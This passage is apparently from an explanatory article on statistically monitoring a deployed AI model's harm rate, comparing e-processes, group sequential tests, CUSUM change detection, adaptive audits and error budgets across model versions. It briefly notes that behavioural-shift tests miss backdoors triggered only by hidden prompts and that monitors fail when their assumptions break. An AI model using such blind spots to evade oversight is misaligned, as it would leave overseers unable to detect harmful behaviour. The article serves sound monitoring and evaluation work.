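If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 1.5 + 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. Whatever has happened so far, the gambler cannot expect to have more money after the next conversation than before it. Mathematicians call a process with this property a supermartingale.

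Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets rich. Suppose they stop playing as soon as they have 40 units. Whatever their stopping rule, their expected money is at most the 1 unit they started with. If they reach 40 with probability p, their expected money is at least 40p, so p is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. In general, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The company can therefore raise an alarm whenever M reaches 40 and keep its false-alarm rate within 2.5%, however often it looks and however long it continues.

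At the five looks in the running example, M is 1.7, 3.0, 11.7, 46.1 and 79.7. The company raises the alarm at look 4, as it does under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, but without having fixed a schedule. It could also have taken the unplanned look at 7,500 conversations after a customer complaint without changing any threshold.

The table compares the cumulative number of harmful conversations that each method needs for an alarm.

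| Look | Count in the example | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Bonferroni | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 31 | 41 | 32 | 34 |
| 2 | 52 | 56 | 61 | 57 | 59 |
| 3 | 80 | 79 | 81 | 80 | 83 |
| 4 | 108 | 102 | 101 | 103 | 108 |
| 5 | 134 | 124 | 121 | 126 | 133 |

The e-process is by far the strictest method at the last look because it keeps some of its permitted error for later looks that may never happen. If the true rate were 1.3%, the final count alone would reach the alarm level 80% of the time under O'Brien–Fleming, 71% under Pocock, 65% under Bonferroni and 41% with the e-process. The e-process's actual false-alarm rate over these five looks is under 1%.

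#### Choosing the bet

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any bet, but the power depends heavily on the choice of bet. Sokolova and Sokolov estimate the average time to an alarm as ln(1/α) divided by the average growth of ln M per observation. The table applies their formula to the company's test. The last column is for a gambler who puts half the money on each bet.

| True harm rate | Bet on 1.5% | Bet on 1.2% | Half on each |
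|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | May never alarm | 19,400 conversations | 23,100 |
| 1.5% | 3,400 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 2% | 1,200 | 2,200 | 1,400 |

The bet on 1.5% loses money on average whenever the true rate is below 1.23%. A company that used only this bet could monitor a model with a rate of 1.2%, which is above tolerance, for years without an alarm. Splitting the money between bets fixes this with little loss, and it is valid because a weighted average of e-processes is an e-process. The gambler can also re-estimate the rate from past conversations before each bet.

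### What replaces independent increments

The company's test requires that, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the next conversation is harmful is at most 1%, given everything the company has seen so far. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) states the condition more generally, requiring each new factor in the product to have an expected value of at most 1, given the earlier factors.

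In some ways this requires less than independent increments. The counts don't have to be close to normally distributed, and the company doesn't have to calculate information or correlations. The harm rate can vary from week to week and can depend on earlier replies, as long as it never rises above 1%. The company can also use the results so far to decide when to stop, how large to make the next batch and what to ask next.

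However, letting testers choose prompts changes what an alarm means. If a tester concentrates on medical questions after seeing a few bad answers, the condition requires a rate of at most 1% for those questions too. An alarm then shows that the rate is above 1% for some kind of question the tester chose, but the average over all users may still be within tolerance.

A company that wants the average can sample prompts with known probabilities and weight the results. In the earlier example, 2% of prompts are risky and account for all the harm. If the company can recognise those prompts, it could raise their share of the sample to 20% and count each harmful reply as a tenth of a harm. The weighted rate still averages 1% for a model at tolerance, and its variance per conversation is about 11 times smaller. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models on a fixed pool of questions,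 uses such weights inside an e-process, together with predicted scores for untested questions. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated questions than earlier methods.

#### Where the condition fails

The 2,000 prompts the company reused in that example happened to include 52 risky ones instead of 40, so a model exactly at tolerance had a harm rate of 1.3% on them. After seeing the first batch, the company has reason to expect a harm rate above 1% in the next one, so the condition fails. With 26 harmful replies per batch, M passes 40 in the seventh batch.

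About 7% of such prompt samples would contain enough risky prompts for the bet on 1.5% to gain money on average, and nearly all of those would eventually cause a false alarm. A gambler who re-estimates the rate would do worse. Re-estimating makes the bet more sensitive to small excesses, including those that arise by chance when the prompts are drawn, so any sample with more than 40 risky prompts would eventually cause a false alarm, and nearly half of all samples have more than 40.

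The alarm would be correct as a claim about those 2,000 prompts. *CELEUS* extends its conclusions from a pool to the wider population by adding a margin that depends only on the size of the pool. If half of a 5% error budget goes to this step, the margin for 2,000 prompts is 3.3 percentage points, far too wide for a tolerance of 1%. The formula allows for any scores between 0 and 1, and a formula that used the low variance of rare harms would give a narrower margin.

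A shared grader error has a similar effect. When the grader flags 1.1% of conversations but the true rate is 1%, the limit on the chance of a false alarm rises from 2.5% to about 13% with the bet on 1.5%. With a bet on 1.1%, a false alarm is certain to occur eventually, after about 75,000 conversations on average. The company has to check the grader separately, for example with a second e-process on a set of anchor items, as *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes.

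Returning users can also break the condition. If someone's last conversation ended in a harmful reply, their next one is more likely to end in one too, so the conditional rate does not stay at 1% when a sample includes both. Betting on only one conversation per user avoids this.

The condition can fail even with new users in every batch. Suppose events in the news make the harm rate 0.5% in half of the batches and 1.5% in the other half, at random. The long-run rate is 1%, which the company tolerates. But in a bad batch, harms in the early conversations are evidence that the later ones will be worse than usual, and the e-process has a 13% chance of a false alarm at the first look alone. With Pocock's boundary and the ordinary binomial variance, the chance is 23%. A company that knows the variance between batches can correct a group sequential or Bonferroni test for it. This e-process has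 no variance term to adjust, so the company would have to change the null hypothesis or construct a different bet.

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) describes such a failure on real data. It applied methods with this kind of guarantee to streams of forecasts. One family of detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested, because the data did not meet the condition. The paper recommends running the deployed software on clean data, counting its false alarms over the planned period, and testing the data for dependence.

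### Audits that choose their own test cases

Developers often test a system on 10 to 50 hand-picked cases, choosing each one after seeing how the system handled the last. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) argue that such an audit can test whether a failure mode exists but can't measure average performance, because the auditor deliberately looks for hard cases. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least some minimum share of inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the system scores below a threshold.

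They test two opposed null hypotheses at once:

- The model's null is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found one.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failure mode within a set number of observations. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

Each null has its own e-process, and the audit ends when either reaches 1/α. The two nulls cannot both be true, so the auditor can use the full error level for each. The auditor has to wait until the search budget runs out to run the second test. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test of the auditor's null can have more power than its error rate, because the auditor might still find something.

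Passing the audit shows the system is sound only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists. A weak auditor passes bad systems, as happened in the experiments.

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and a simulated model with a required accuracy of 85%. In the failing versions, accuracy in chemistry was between 25% and 77%, depending on the severity of the fault and the level of the question. The adaptive auditor did not receive the questions' subjects. It trained small neural networks on the results so far to predict where the model would fail, and used those predictions to choose its next question. Zhou and colleagues ran each setting 100 times with at most 250 questions and an error level of 5%.

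Adaptive auditors found the fault much more often than auditors whose sampling plan was fixed in advance, who frequently passed the faulty model. The best method re-estimated the failure rate before each bet and allowed for a period of searching before the first success. An auditor who knew where the fault was could finish in 15 to 25 questions. When there was no fault, no method reported one. Zero false reports in 100 runs is compatible with a true false-report rate of up to about 3%, so the result supports the 5% guarantee.

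The second experiment audited a language model that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, so an evaluation of the average would have missed that 11 of the 28 categories fell below it. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often, and the same method again had the highest power of those that were not given the weak categories in advance.

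An audit can reach a conclusion from about 20 observations because these faults are large. If a subgroup's accuracy is 60% and the requirement is 85%, an auditor who bets on exactly 60% needs about 16 observations on average at the 5% level. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1.5% from 1% takes about 2,700 observations at the same level. A small adaptive audit is therefore a good way to look for a type of request that the assistant often handles badly, but it is no use for measuring a rare harm.

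Zhou and colleagues add that if the auditor writes the test cases or has a model generate them, the conclusions apply to those cases. A subgroup that fails might be rarer among real users than the 5% minimum.

### Testing for any change in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to ask whether a model still behaves like an approved earlier version. They send each prompt to both versions and have a scoring tool rate both replies, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, converts each score s into a number φ(s) between −0.5 and 0.5. The gambler's money is multiplied by

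1 + φ(score of the old version's reply) − φ(score of the new version's reply)

If the versions behave identically, the difference averages zero and the money does not grow on average. If they differ, the network gradually learns which scores each version produces more often, and the money starts to grow. To tolerate small changes, Richter and colleagues divide each factor by a constant slightly above 1.

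This design avoids some of the shared errors described above. The old version answers every new prompt, so the comparison does not depend on one old baseline sample. If the two versions are identical, their scores have the same distribution on every prompt, so neither an unlucky set of prompts nor a consistently biased grader can push the false alarm rate above the 5% limit. This protection applies only when testing for exact equality. If the test tolerates small changes, the choice of prompts matters again.

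To test detection, they removed the safety training from three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and saved ten altered versions of each. They ran the test 48 times per version with up to 2,000 prompts. For Llama 3, the test detected the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for those further away. They also compared Llama 3's translations with those of a model trained for many languages. Here the test allowed for as much change as a different style of prompt would cause, and it found the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples.

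The evidence on false alarms is more limited. When each model was compared with itself, false alarm rates were below 5% over 4,000 prompts, but with 24 runs per model, that means at most one false alarm each. In two settings of the test with a tolerance, 3 of 24 runs raised a false alarm. This could be chance, since three or more would occur about 12% of the time at a true rate of 5%. Another possible cause is error in the estimated distance between the two models, because the tolerance depends on that estimate.

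The test responds to improvements as well as deterioration, and the translation result was an improvement. It also isn't designed to detect isolated changes such as a backdoor, which alters behaviour only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. Because the test takes few resources, a company could use it as a screen after fine-tuning and measure the harm rate after any alarm.

### Power compared with group sequential designs

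Sokolova and Sokolov compared the two approaches in simulated trials with up to 200 patients per arm, response rates of 30% and 45%, and a one-sided error of 2.5%. They recalculated an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary for each schedule and kept the e-process threshold at 40. The sample sizes in the table are averages when the treatment works.

| Schedule | Power, group sequential | Power, e-process | Patients per arm, group sequential | Patients per arm, e-process |
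|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 planned looks | 87% | 69% | 150 | 154 |
| 20 planned looks | 86% | 72% | 140 | 139 |
| 5 looks at random times | 87% | 68% | 158 | 160 |

The average trial was about equally long under both methods, but the e-process missed effective treatments more often. Across 18 combinations of response rates and looks, the gap in power ranged from 1.6 percentage points for a large effect to 28.5 for a small one, where the group sequential test had 55% power and the e-process 26%. These figures are for well-chosen bets. In the 20-look trial, staking 10% of the money each time instead of the best 31% cut the e-process's power to 12%, and staking 50% cut it to 59%.

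They also report that the ranking reverses under continuous monitoring, with a test after every pair of patients: the e-process had 75% power and the group sequential boundary only 10%. This result is doubtful because the boundary had a false-alarm rate of 4.3% instead of the target 2.5%. The recalculation had therefore failed, probably because the normal approximation breaks down when there are only a handful of patients. In large-sample theory, an O'Brien–Fleming boundary under continuous monitoring has a final critical value of 2.24 and would have about 86% power in this trial. The e-process is simpler to use with continuous monitoring, but the simulation does not show that it is more powerful.

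E-values have a much clearer advantage over uncorrected testing. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated a study with 100 looks. An e-value procedure with a 5% limit gave false positives 2.2% of the time, and uncorrected testing did so 37.6% of the time.

Brannath and Fischer's work helps to explain the loss of power. They prove that e-value tests are formally equivalent to adaptive trial designs, which let investigators change a trial midway. A group sequential test can also be written as a bet. The bettor's wealth at any moment is the probability that the test will still reject if the null hypothesis is true, divided by 2.5%. It starts at 1 and ends at 40 if the test rejects or 0 if it does not. A group sequential test uses all its permitted error by the last planned look, so no wealth is left if it has not rejected by then. The usual e-process keeps some wealth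 in reserve so that testing can continue.

In a clearance test, a gambler who stakes everything on each conversation being harmless needs 368 clean conversations in a row to multiply their money by 40. A single exact test at the 2.5% level needs the same number, but one harmful reply loses the gambler everything. A gambler who bets on a harmful-reply rate of 0.5% needs 733 clean conversations, but a harmful reply only halves their money. Kaur's figure of 915 clean prompts to multiply the money by 100 comes from the second bet.

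The gap can also narrow if the gambler knows when the evaluation will end. Baas and colleagues calculate the bets that give the highest power, or the smallest average sample size, for a fixed maximum number of patients. They find that these designs can compete with standard ones and outperform the usual likelihood ratio. A company with a firm end date could choose its bets the same way.

Sokolova and Sokolov recommend group sequential methods when the looks are planned and power matters most, and e-processes when people are likely to look at unplanned times or continue past the planned end. For the assistant, that favours a group sequential boundary for a five-batch evaluation after release, if the company draws fresh conversations and can calculate the variance. An e-process is better suited to a check that runs as long as the service does. Bonferroni is a reasonable choice when there are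 only a few looks and nobody can estimate the statistic's covariances well.

The company can also run two methods on the same data. If either one may trigger an alarm, their error rates have to add up to the permitted total. The company could allocate 2% to an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for the first five batches and 0.5% to an e-process, which would then need to reach 200 instead of 40 to raise an alarm. After the planned looks, the e-process can continue from its current value.

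## What if the model, its users or the scoring change between checks?

A group sequential test pools all the data collected so far, on the assumption that the harm rate is fixed. If an update changes that rate between checks, the pooled count estimates a weighted average of the old and new rates, which may not be the rate of any version people have used.

Suppose the assistant's true rate of harmful conversations is 1% for four batches, and an update then doubles it to 2%. If every batch contains its average number of harmful conversations, the total after five batches is 80 + 40 = 120, compared with the 100 expected at 1%. The pooled rate is 1.2% and its Z is 20/9.95, or 2.01. That is below Pocock's boundary of 2.41 and just below O'Brien and Fleming's 2.04, so the evaluation ends without an alarm. The fifth batch alone has a surplus of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.45, which gives a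 Z of 4.49.

Real counts vary, so the pooled count would still reach the alarm level at the fifth look about 48% of the time under O'Brien–Fleming and 37% under Pocock. A test of the last batch alone, with a critical value of 2.41, would detect the change 94% of the time.

The update breaks the assumption that all the batches measure the same thing. The increments are still independent, because each batch is a fresh sample, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds as long as every version stays within the 1% tolerance.

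Pooling can also cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the first two batches contain 52 harmful conversations, not quite enough for an alarm, and the company then fixes the problem. A third batch with 27 is normal for a model with a 1% rate, but it brings the total to 79 and triggers Pocock's alarm, mostly because of a version that is no longer in use. In a clearance test, an old version's low rate can hide a higher rate in the new one. If the old version has 8,000 conversations at 0.5% and the new one has 2,000 at 2%, a single test on the pooled data has a Z of −2.01 and clears the system, even though the current version's rate is twice the tolerance.

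### Finding out what changed

A model update is only one possible reason for 40 harmful conversations in the fifth batch. In an earlier example, 2% of prompts were risky and the assistant answered half of those harmfully. If the share of risky prompts rises to 4%, the harm rate doubles from 1% to 2% even though the model has not changed. A new grader could have a similar effect. If it catches 95% of harmful conversations but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it would flag 1.94% of conversations when only 1% are harmful.

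The company can separate these causes if it has kept old prompts and replies. To test for a change in the model, it can run the old prompts through the new version and score the replies with the old grader. To test for a change in the scoring, it can regrade the old replies with the new grader. If neither changes the result, a change in the users is the likely cause. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a permanent set of prompts and a fresh set that reflects new conditions. It also measures how often two versions choose a different type of response, such as answering or refusing. This comparison shows which requests need inspection, but it misses changes in the content of an answer.

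Some updates happen without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan notes that a grader's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison only if they are the same both times.

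Changing a model's settings can also change its behaviour. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour hardly changed until the harmful share reached 90%, but with reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as that share grew. A company that shortens or disables reasoning should treat the result as a new version, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

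If the company knows when the change happened, it can compare the data before and after. In the running example, comparing the fifth batch with the previous four gives a Z of 3.67. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes such tests for predictive medical systems, assuming that data are identically distributed within each period but not across periods. It uses separate tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance larger than a chosen margin, because many changes do no harm. For example, a rise from 0.3% to 0.6% would leave the assistant within its tolerance.

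The right method depends on what the company needs to decide.

| Situation | Question | Method | What the error limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen version, with a planned end | Is its harm rate above 1%? | Group sequential test | The chance of a false alarm by the last look |
| One service watched indefinitely | Has its harm rate risen? | Change detection | Usually, how often false alarms occur |
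| A series of versions, each needing approval | Is this version acceptable? | An error budget across versions | The chance of ever approving an unacceptable version |

### Detecting a change at an unknown time

An e-process can run indefinitely, but it too can be slow to respond after a long clean period. With the earlier bet on a rate of 1.5%, a batch with X harmful conversations changes the logarithm of the gambler's money by

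ℓ = 0.4105X − 10.13

A batch with 20 harmful conversations lowers it by 1.9, and one with 40 raises it by 6.3. After 51 batches at 1%, the gambler has lost nearly everything and needs many bad batches to recover.

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

W_k = max(0, W_{k−1} + ℓ_k)

The company raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that this rule is equivalent to considering every possible starting date for the change and using the one with the strongest evidence. Good results from before that date no longer count against an alarm.

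The usual measure of false alarms here is the average run length, the average time to an alarm if no change ever occurs. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, describe a general bound for rules built from e-processes. If the threshold is b = ln A, the average run length is at least A, and the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/A. A company with weekly batches that will accept an average of one false alarm in ten years can set A to 520, so b is 6.25. Its chance of a false alarm in the first year is at most 10%.

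The table shows how many bad batches each method needs after the rate rises from 1% to 2%, assuming every batch contains its average count. In the restarted version, the gambler sets aside a share 1/(s(s + 1)) of the original money for a new bet starting at batch s.

| Clean batches before the change | Pooled Z after one bad batch | Bad batches needed: one e-process | Bad batches needed: restarted e-process | Bad batches needed: CUSUM |
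|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.49 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 51 | 0.62 | 17 | 2 | 1 |

Allowing for chance variation, CUSUM would detect a rise to 2% in the first bad batch about half the time, and by the second about 96% of the time. The detection delay is roughly ln A divided by the average gain in W per batch after the change. For a rise to 1.5%, this is 6.25/2.19, or about three batches. The actual average is somewhat longer because W usually overshoots the threshold. If false alarms are rare and the company has guessed the new rate correctly, no rule with the same average run length can have a much shorter worst-case delay. If the rate rises only to 1.2%, W still tends to fall, so detection could take a very long time.

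A simpler rule, the Shewhart chart, tests only the latest batch. For an average run length of at least 520 batches, it would have to set the alarm at 35 harmful conversations in one batch. That works well for a rise to 2%, but a rise to 1.5% would take about five batches to detect because the chart discards evidence from earlier bad batches.

### Why this is not a lifetime type I error

False alarms can still be likely when the average run length is 520 batches. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) gives the example of independent tests that each have the same small chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 1 in 520 per week, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% in the first year and 63% within ten years, and a false alarm is certain eventually. By contrast, a lifetime type I error of 2.5% means that 97.5% of acceptable services will never have a false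 alarm.

The restarted e-process gives that lifetime guarantee but takes longer to detect a change. After 51 clean batches, it would take about five batches to detect a rise to 1.5%, compared with CUSUM's three. Saha and Ramdas show that, for their detectors, the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. Their detectors are not given the normal rate in advance, so if the change comes early enough, the new rate can look like the normal one, and a detector with a lifetime guarantee may never raise an alarm.

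A third option is to limit the chance that a false alarm occurs before a fixed date, but that limit does not hold over a longer period. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, set thresholds for CUSUM and a related rule to give a 5% false-alarm rate over 5,000 queries. With the same thresholds over 20,000 queries, the rate rose to between 19% and 27%.

For the assistant, the average run length is a reasonable measure if an alarm only starts a review, because the company can investigate and restart the monitor. A lifetime limit makes more sense if the company would permanently withdraw the product after an alarm.

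### When normal behaviour already varies

All these calculations assume that the company knows what normal data look like. Xie treats a deployed model's interactions as a dependent process and points out that a system's behaviour can shift when its search results, outside tools or refusal policies change, even if the model does not. Xie therefore recommends scoring each interaction and looking for a change in the distribution of the scores given the history so far.

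This proposal frames the problem and includes no experiments, but the earlier example, in which news events move the harm rate between 0.5% and 1.5% at random, shows why it matters. Two or three bad batches in a row are often enough to trigger the CUSUM above, so it would raise a false alarm about once every 12 batches instead of once in 520 or more, even though the long-run rate is within tolerance. The company would need to estimate this normal variation from past data and set its threshold accordingly. Xie adds that after a real change, the company may have to suspend guarantees based on the old data and rebuild them.

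### Combining human labels with model judgments

Human labels are expensive, and a company may have only a few per day. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them with a model's judgments. At each step, their estimate of the error rate is

average human label + η × (model's average on unlabelled items − model's average on human-labelled items)

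The number η controls how much the estimate relies on the grader model. If people label a random selection of items, the grader's bias affects both averages equally and cancels. The estimate is therefore correct on average even if the company replaces the grader between steps, as long as one grader scores all the items within each step. A poor grader only makes the estimate less precise.

The earlier grader catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 2 in every 1,000 harmless ones. If the assistant's harm rate is 1% and there are 15 machine-graded conversations for each human-labelled one, the best η is 0.77, which cuts the variance by 69%. A batch of 2,000 human labels and 30,000 machine grades would then be as informative as about 6,400 human labels alone.

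The gains in the experiments were smaller. Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model's errors on exam-style questions, with one human label and 15 unlabelled questions per step. They introduced harder questions at step 200. The average error rate since the start exceeded the permitted level at step 280, and their method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using human labels alone. The alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest judge and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. In a separate test without a harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

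Part of the delay occurs because the method tests the average error rate since monitoring began, so 80 steps passed before the new errors outweighed the 200 good steps at the start. A longer clean period would delay the alarm further. The method also has to allow for a wider range of possible estimates as η increases, which offsets some of the benefit of the lower variance. A company that wants to catch sudden changes could use the same combined estimates in a change detector, but it would have to recalculate the false-alarm rate.

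### One error budget for many versions

A company that releases a new version every month has to decide whether each one is acceptable. If each decision has a fixed chance of error, at least one mistake becomes almost certain over time. Dubey and Huo calculate that if 100 independent certificates each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. Dividing a total error allowance of 5% among the certificates reduces that chance to 4.9%.

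An equal split requires the company to know how many versions there will be. The decreasing schedule mentioned earlier for an unlimited number of looks avoids this. Numbering the versions from k = 0, version k gets an error level of

α / ((k + 1)(k + 2)) = α × (1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2))

In the sum of these levels, each subtracted fraction cancels the next one added, so the first n versions together use α × (1 − 1/(n + 1)). This total approaches α as n grows but never exceeds it.

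With a total error of 2.5%, the number of conversations needed rises slowly for later versions. The last column gives the number needed for a 90% chance of clearing a version whose true harm rate is 0.5%, using a single test against the 1% tolerance.

| Version | Error level | Critical value | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.25% | −2.24 | 3,900 |
| 2nd | 0.42% | −2.64 | 5,000 |
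| 10th | 0.023% | −3.51 | 7,700 |
| 50th | 0.001% | −4.27 | 10,600 |

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses this schedule to decide when to replace a working controller, such as one for a robot, with one trained in simulation. Before the candidate acts in the real environment, it is tested on data from the current controller. Each past action is weighted by how much more or less likely the candidate would have been to choose it than the current controller was.

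Passing a successful test's error level on to the next test also makes the schedule less strict. This is valid because the guarantee limits only the chance of ever approving an unsafe version. If the approved version is safe, the test has made no error. If it is unsafe, an error has already occurred, and later errors don't increase the chance of making at least one. During a run of approvals, the level settles at about 65% of α instead of shrinking towards zero.

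In three simulated tasks with 20 runs each, the method stayed within its 10% limit on the chance of ever deploying an unsafe controller, but 20 runs are too few to test that limit closely. The method also assumes that the real environment does not change, so it would cover new versions of an AI assistant but not new kinds of users.

An error budget also needs a standard that stays the same across versions. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) describes a simple policy that approves any update shown to be not much worse than the current version, testing each one at the same error level. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, ten updates could each pass this comparison while the harm rate rose from 1% to 2%. According to the paper, neither this policy nor one that compares every update with the original version at a fixed error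 level gives an error-rate guarantee. A fixed tolerance prevents the gradual decline, but the company still has to divide the error budget among the versions.

### What can carry over to a new version

The company cannot count the old version's replies towards the new version's harm rate unless it has separate evidence that the two behave the same way. Settings based on the old version may also fail. Dubey and Huo replaced a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a smaller one in a system that returns a set of possible answers. They wanted the set to omit the correct answer at most 10% of the time. When they used fresh data to choose the cut-off for including an answer, the miss rate was 9.9% on average. When they used the old model's scores, it was 16.4%.

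If the company rejects a candidate and keeps the current version, its data on the current version remain valid. For this reason, Tangri and Calliess keep their data after rejecting a candidate and discard them after promoting one. They can test another candidate on the same data only because nobody used those data, or the results of tests on them, to design that candidate.

A company can often reuse old prompts even when it can't reuse old replies, because it can run the prompts through the new version. But developers may learn from the results and improve the model on those prompts without making it safer in general. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, limit this by telling the developer only whether each version passed. Ten versions then create 1,023 possible tests, since each new version can depend on all the earlier pass-or-fail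 results. Dividing a 2.5% error level equally among them gives a critical value of 4.06, compared with 2.81 for ten versions tested on fresh data. Feng, Pennello and colleagues recover some of the lost power by reusing the error level of successful tests and allowing for the similarity between versions, but collecting new prompts will often be cheaper for an AI developer.

Evidence against the whole deployment can carry over from one version to the next even when the data cannot be pooled to estimate a single rate. Dubey and Huo test the claim that every version has kept its miss rate within its own allowance, using one e-process that runs through all the updates without being reset. The operator must choose each new version before collecting the data that set its allowance, and must count every attempt against a shared error budget, including discarded ones. In a simulation with an update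 every 100 queries and a miss rate four percentage points too high, this monitor detected the problem 99.9% of the time. Monitors that restarted at each update, with the error divided among them, detected it less than 5% of the time because no version ran long enough to provide enough evidence. An alarm from the combined monitor does not identify which version was at fault, so the operator still has to test the current version separately.
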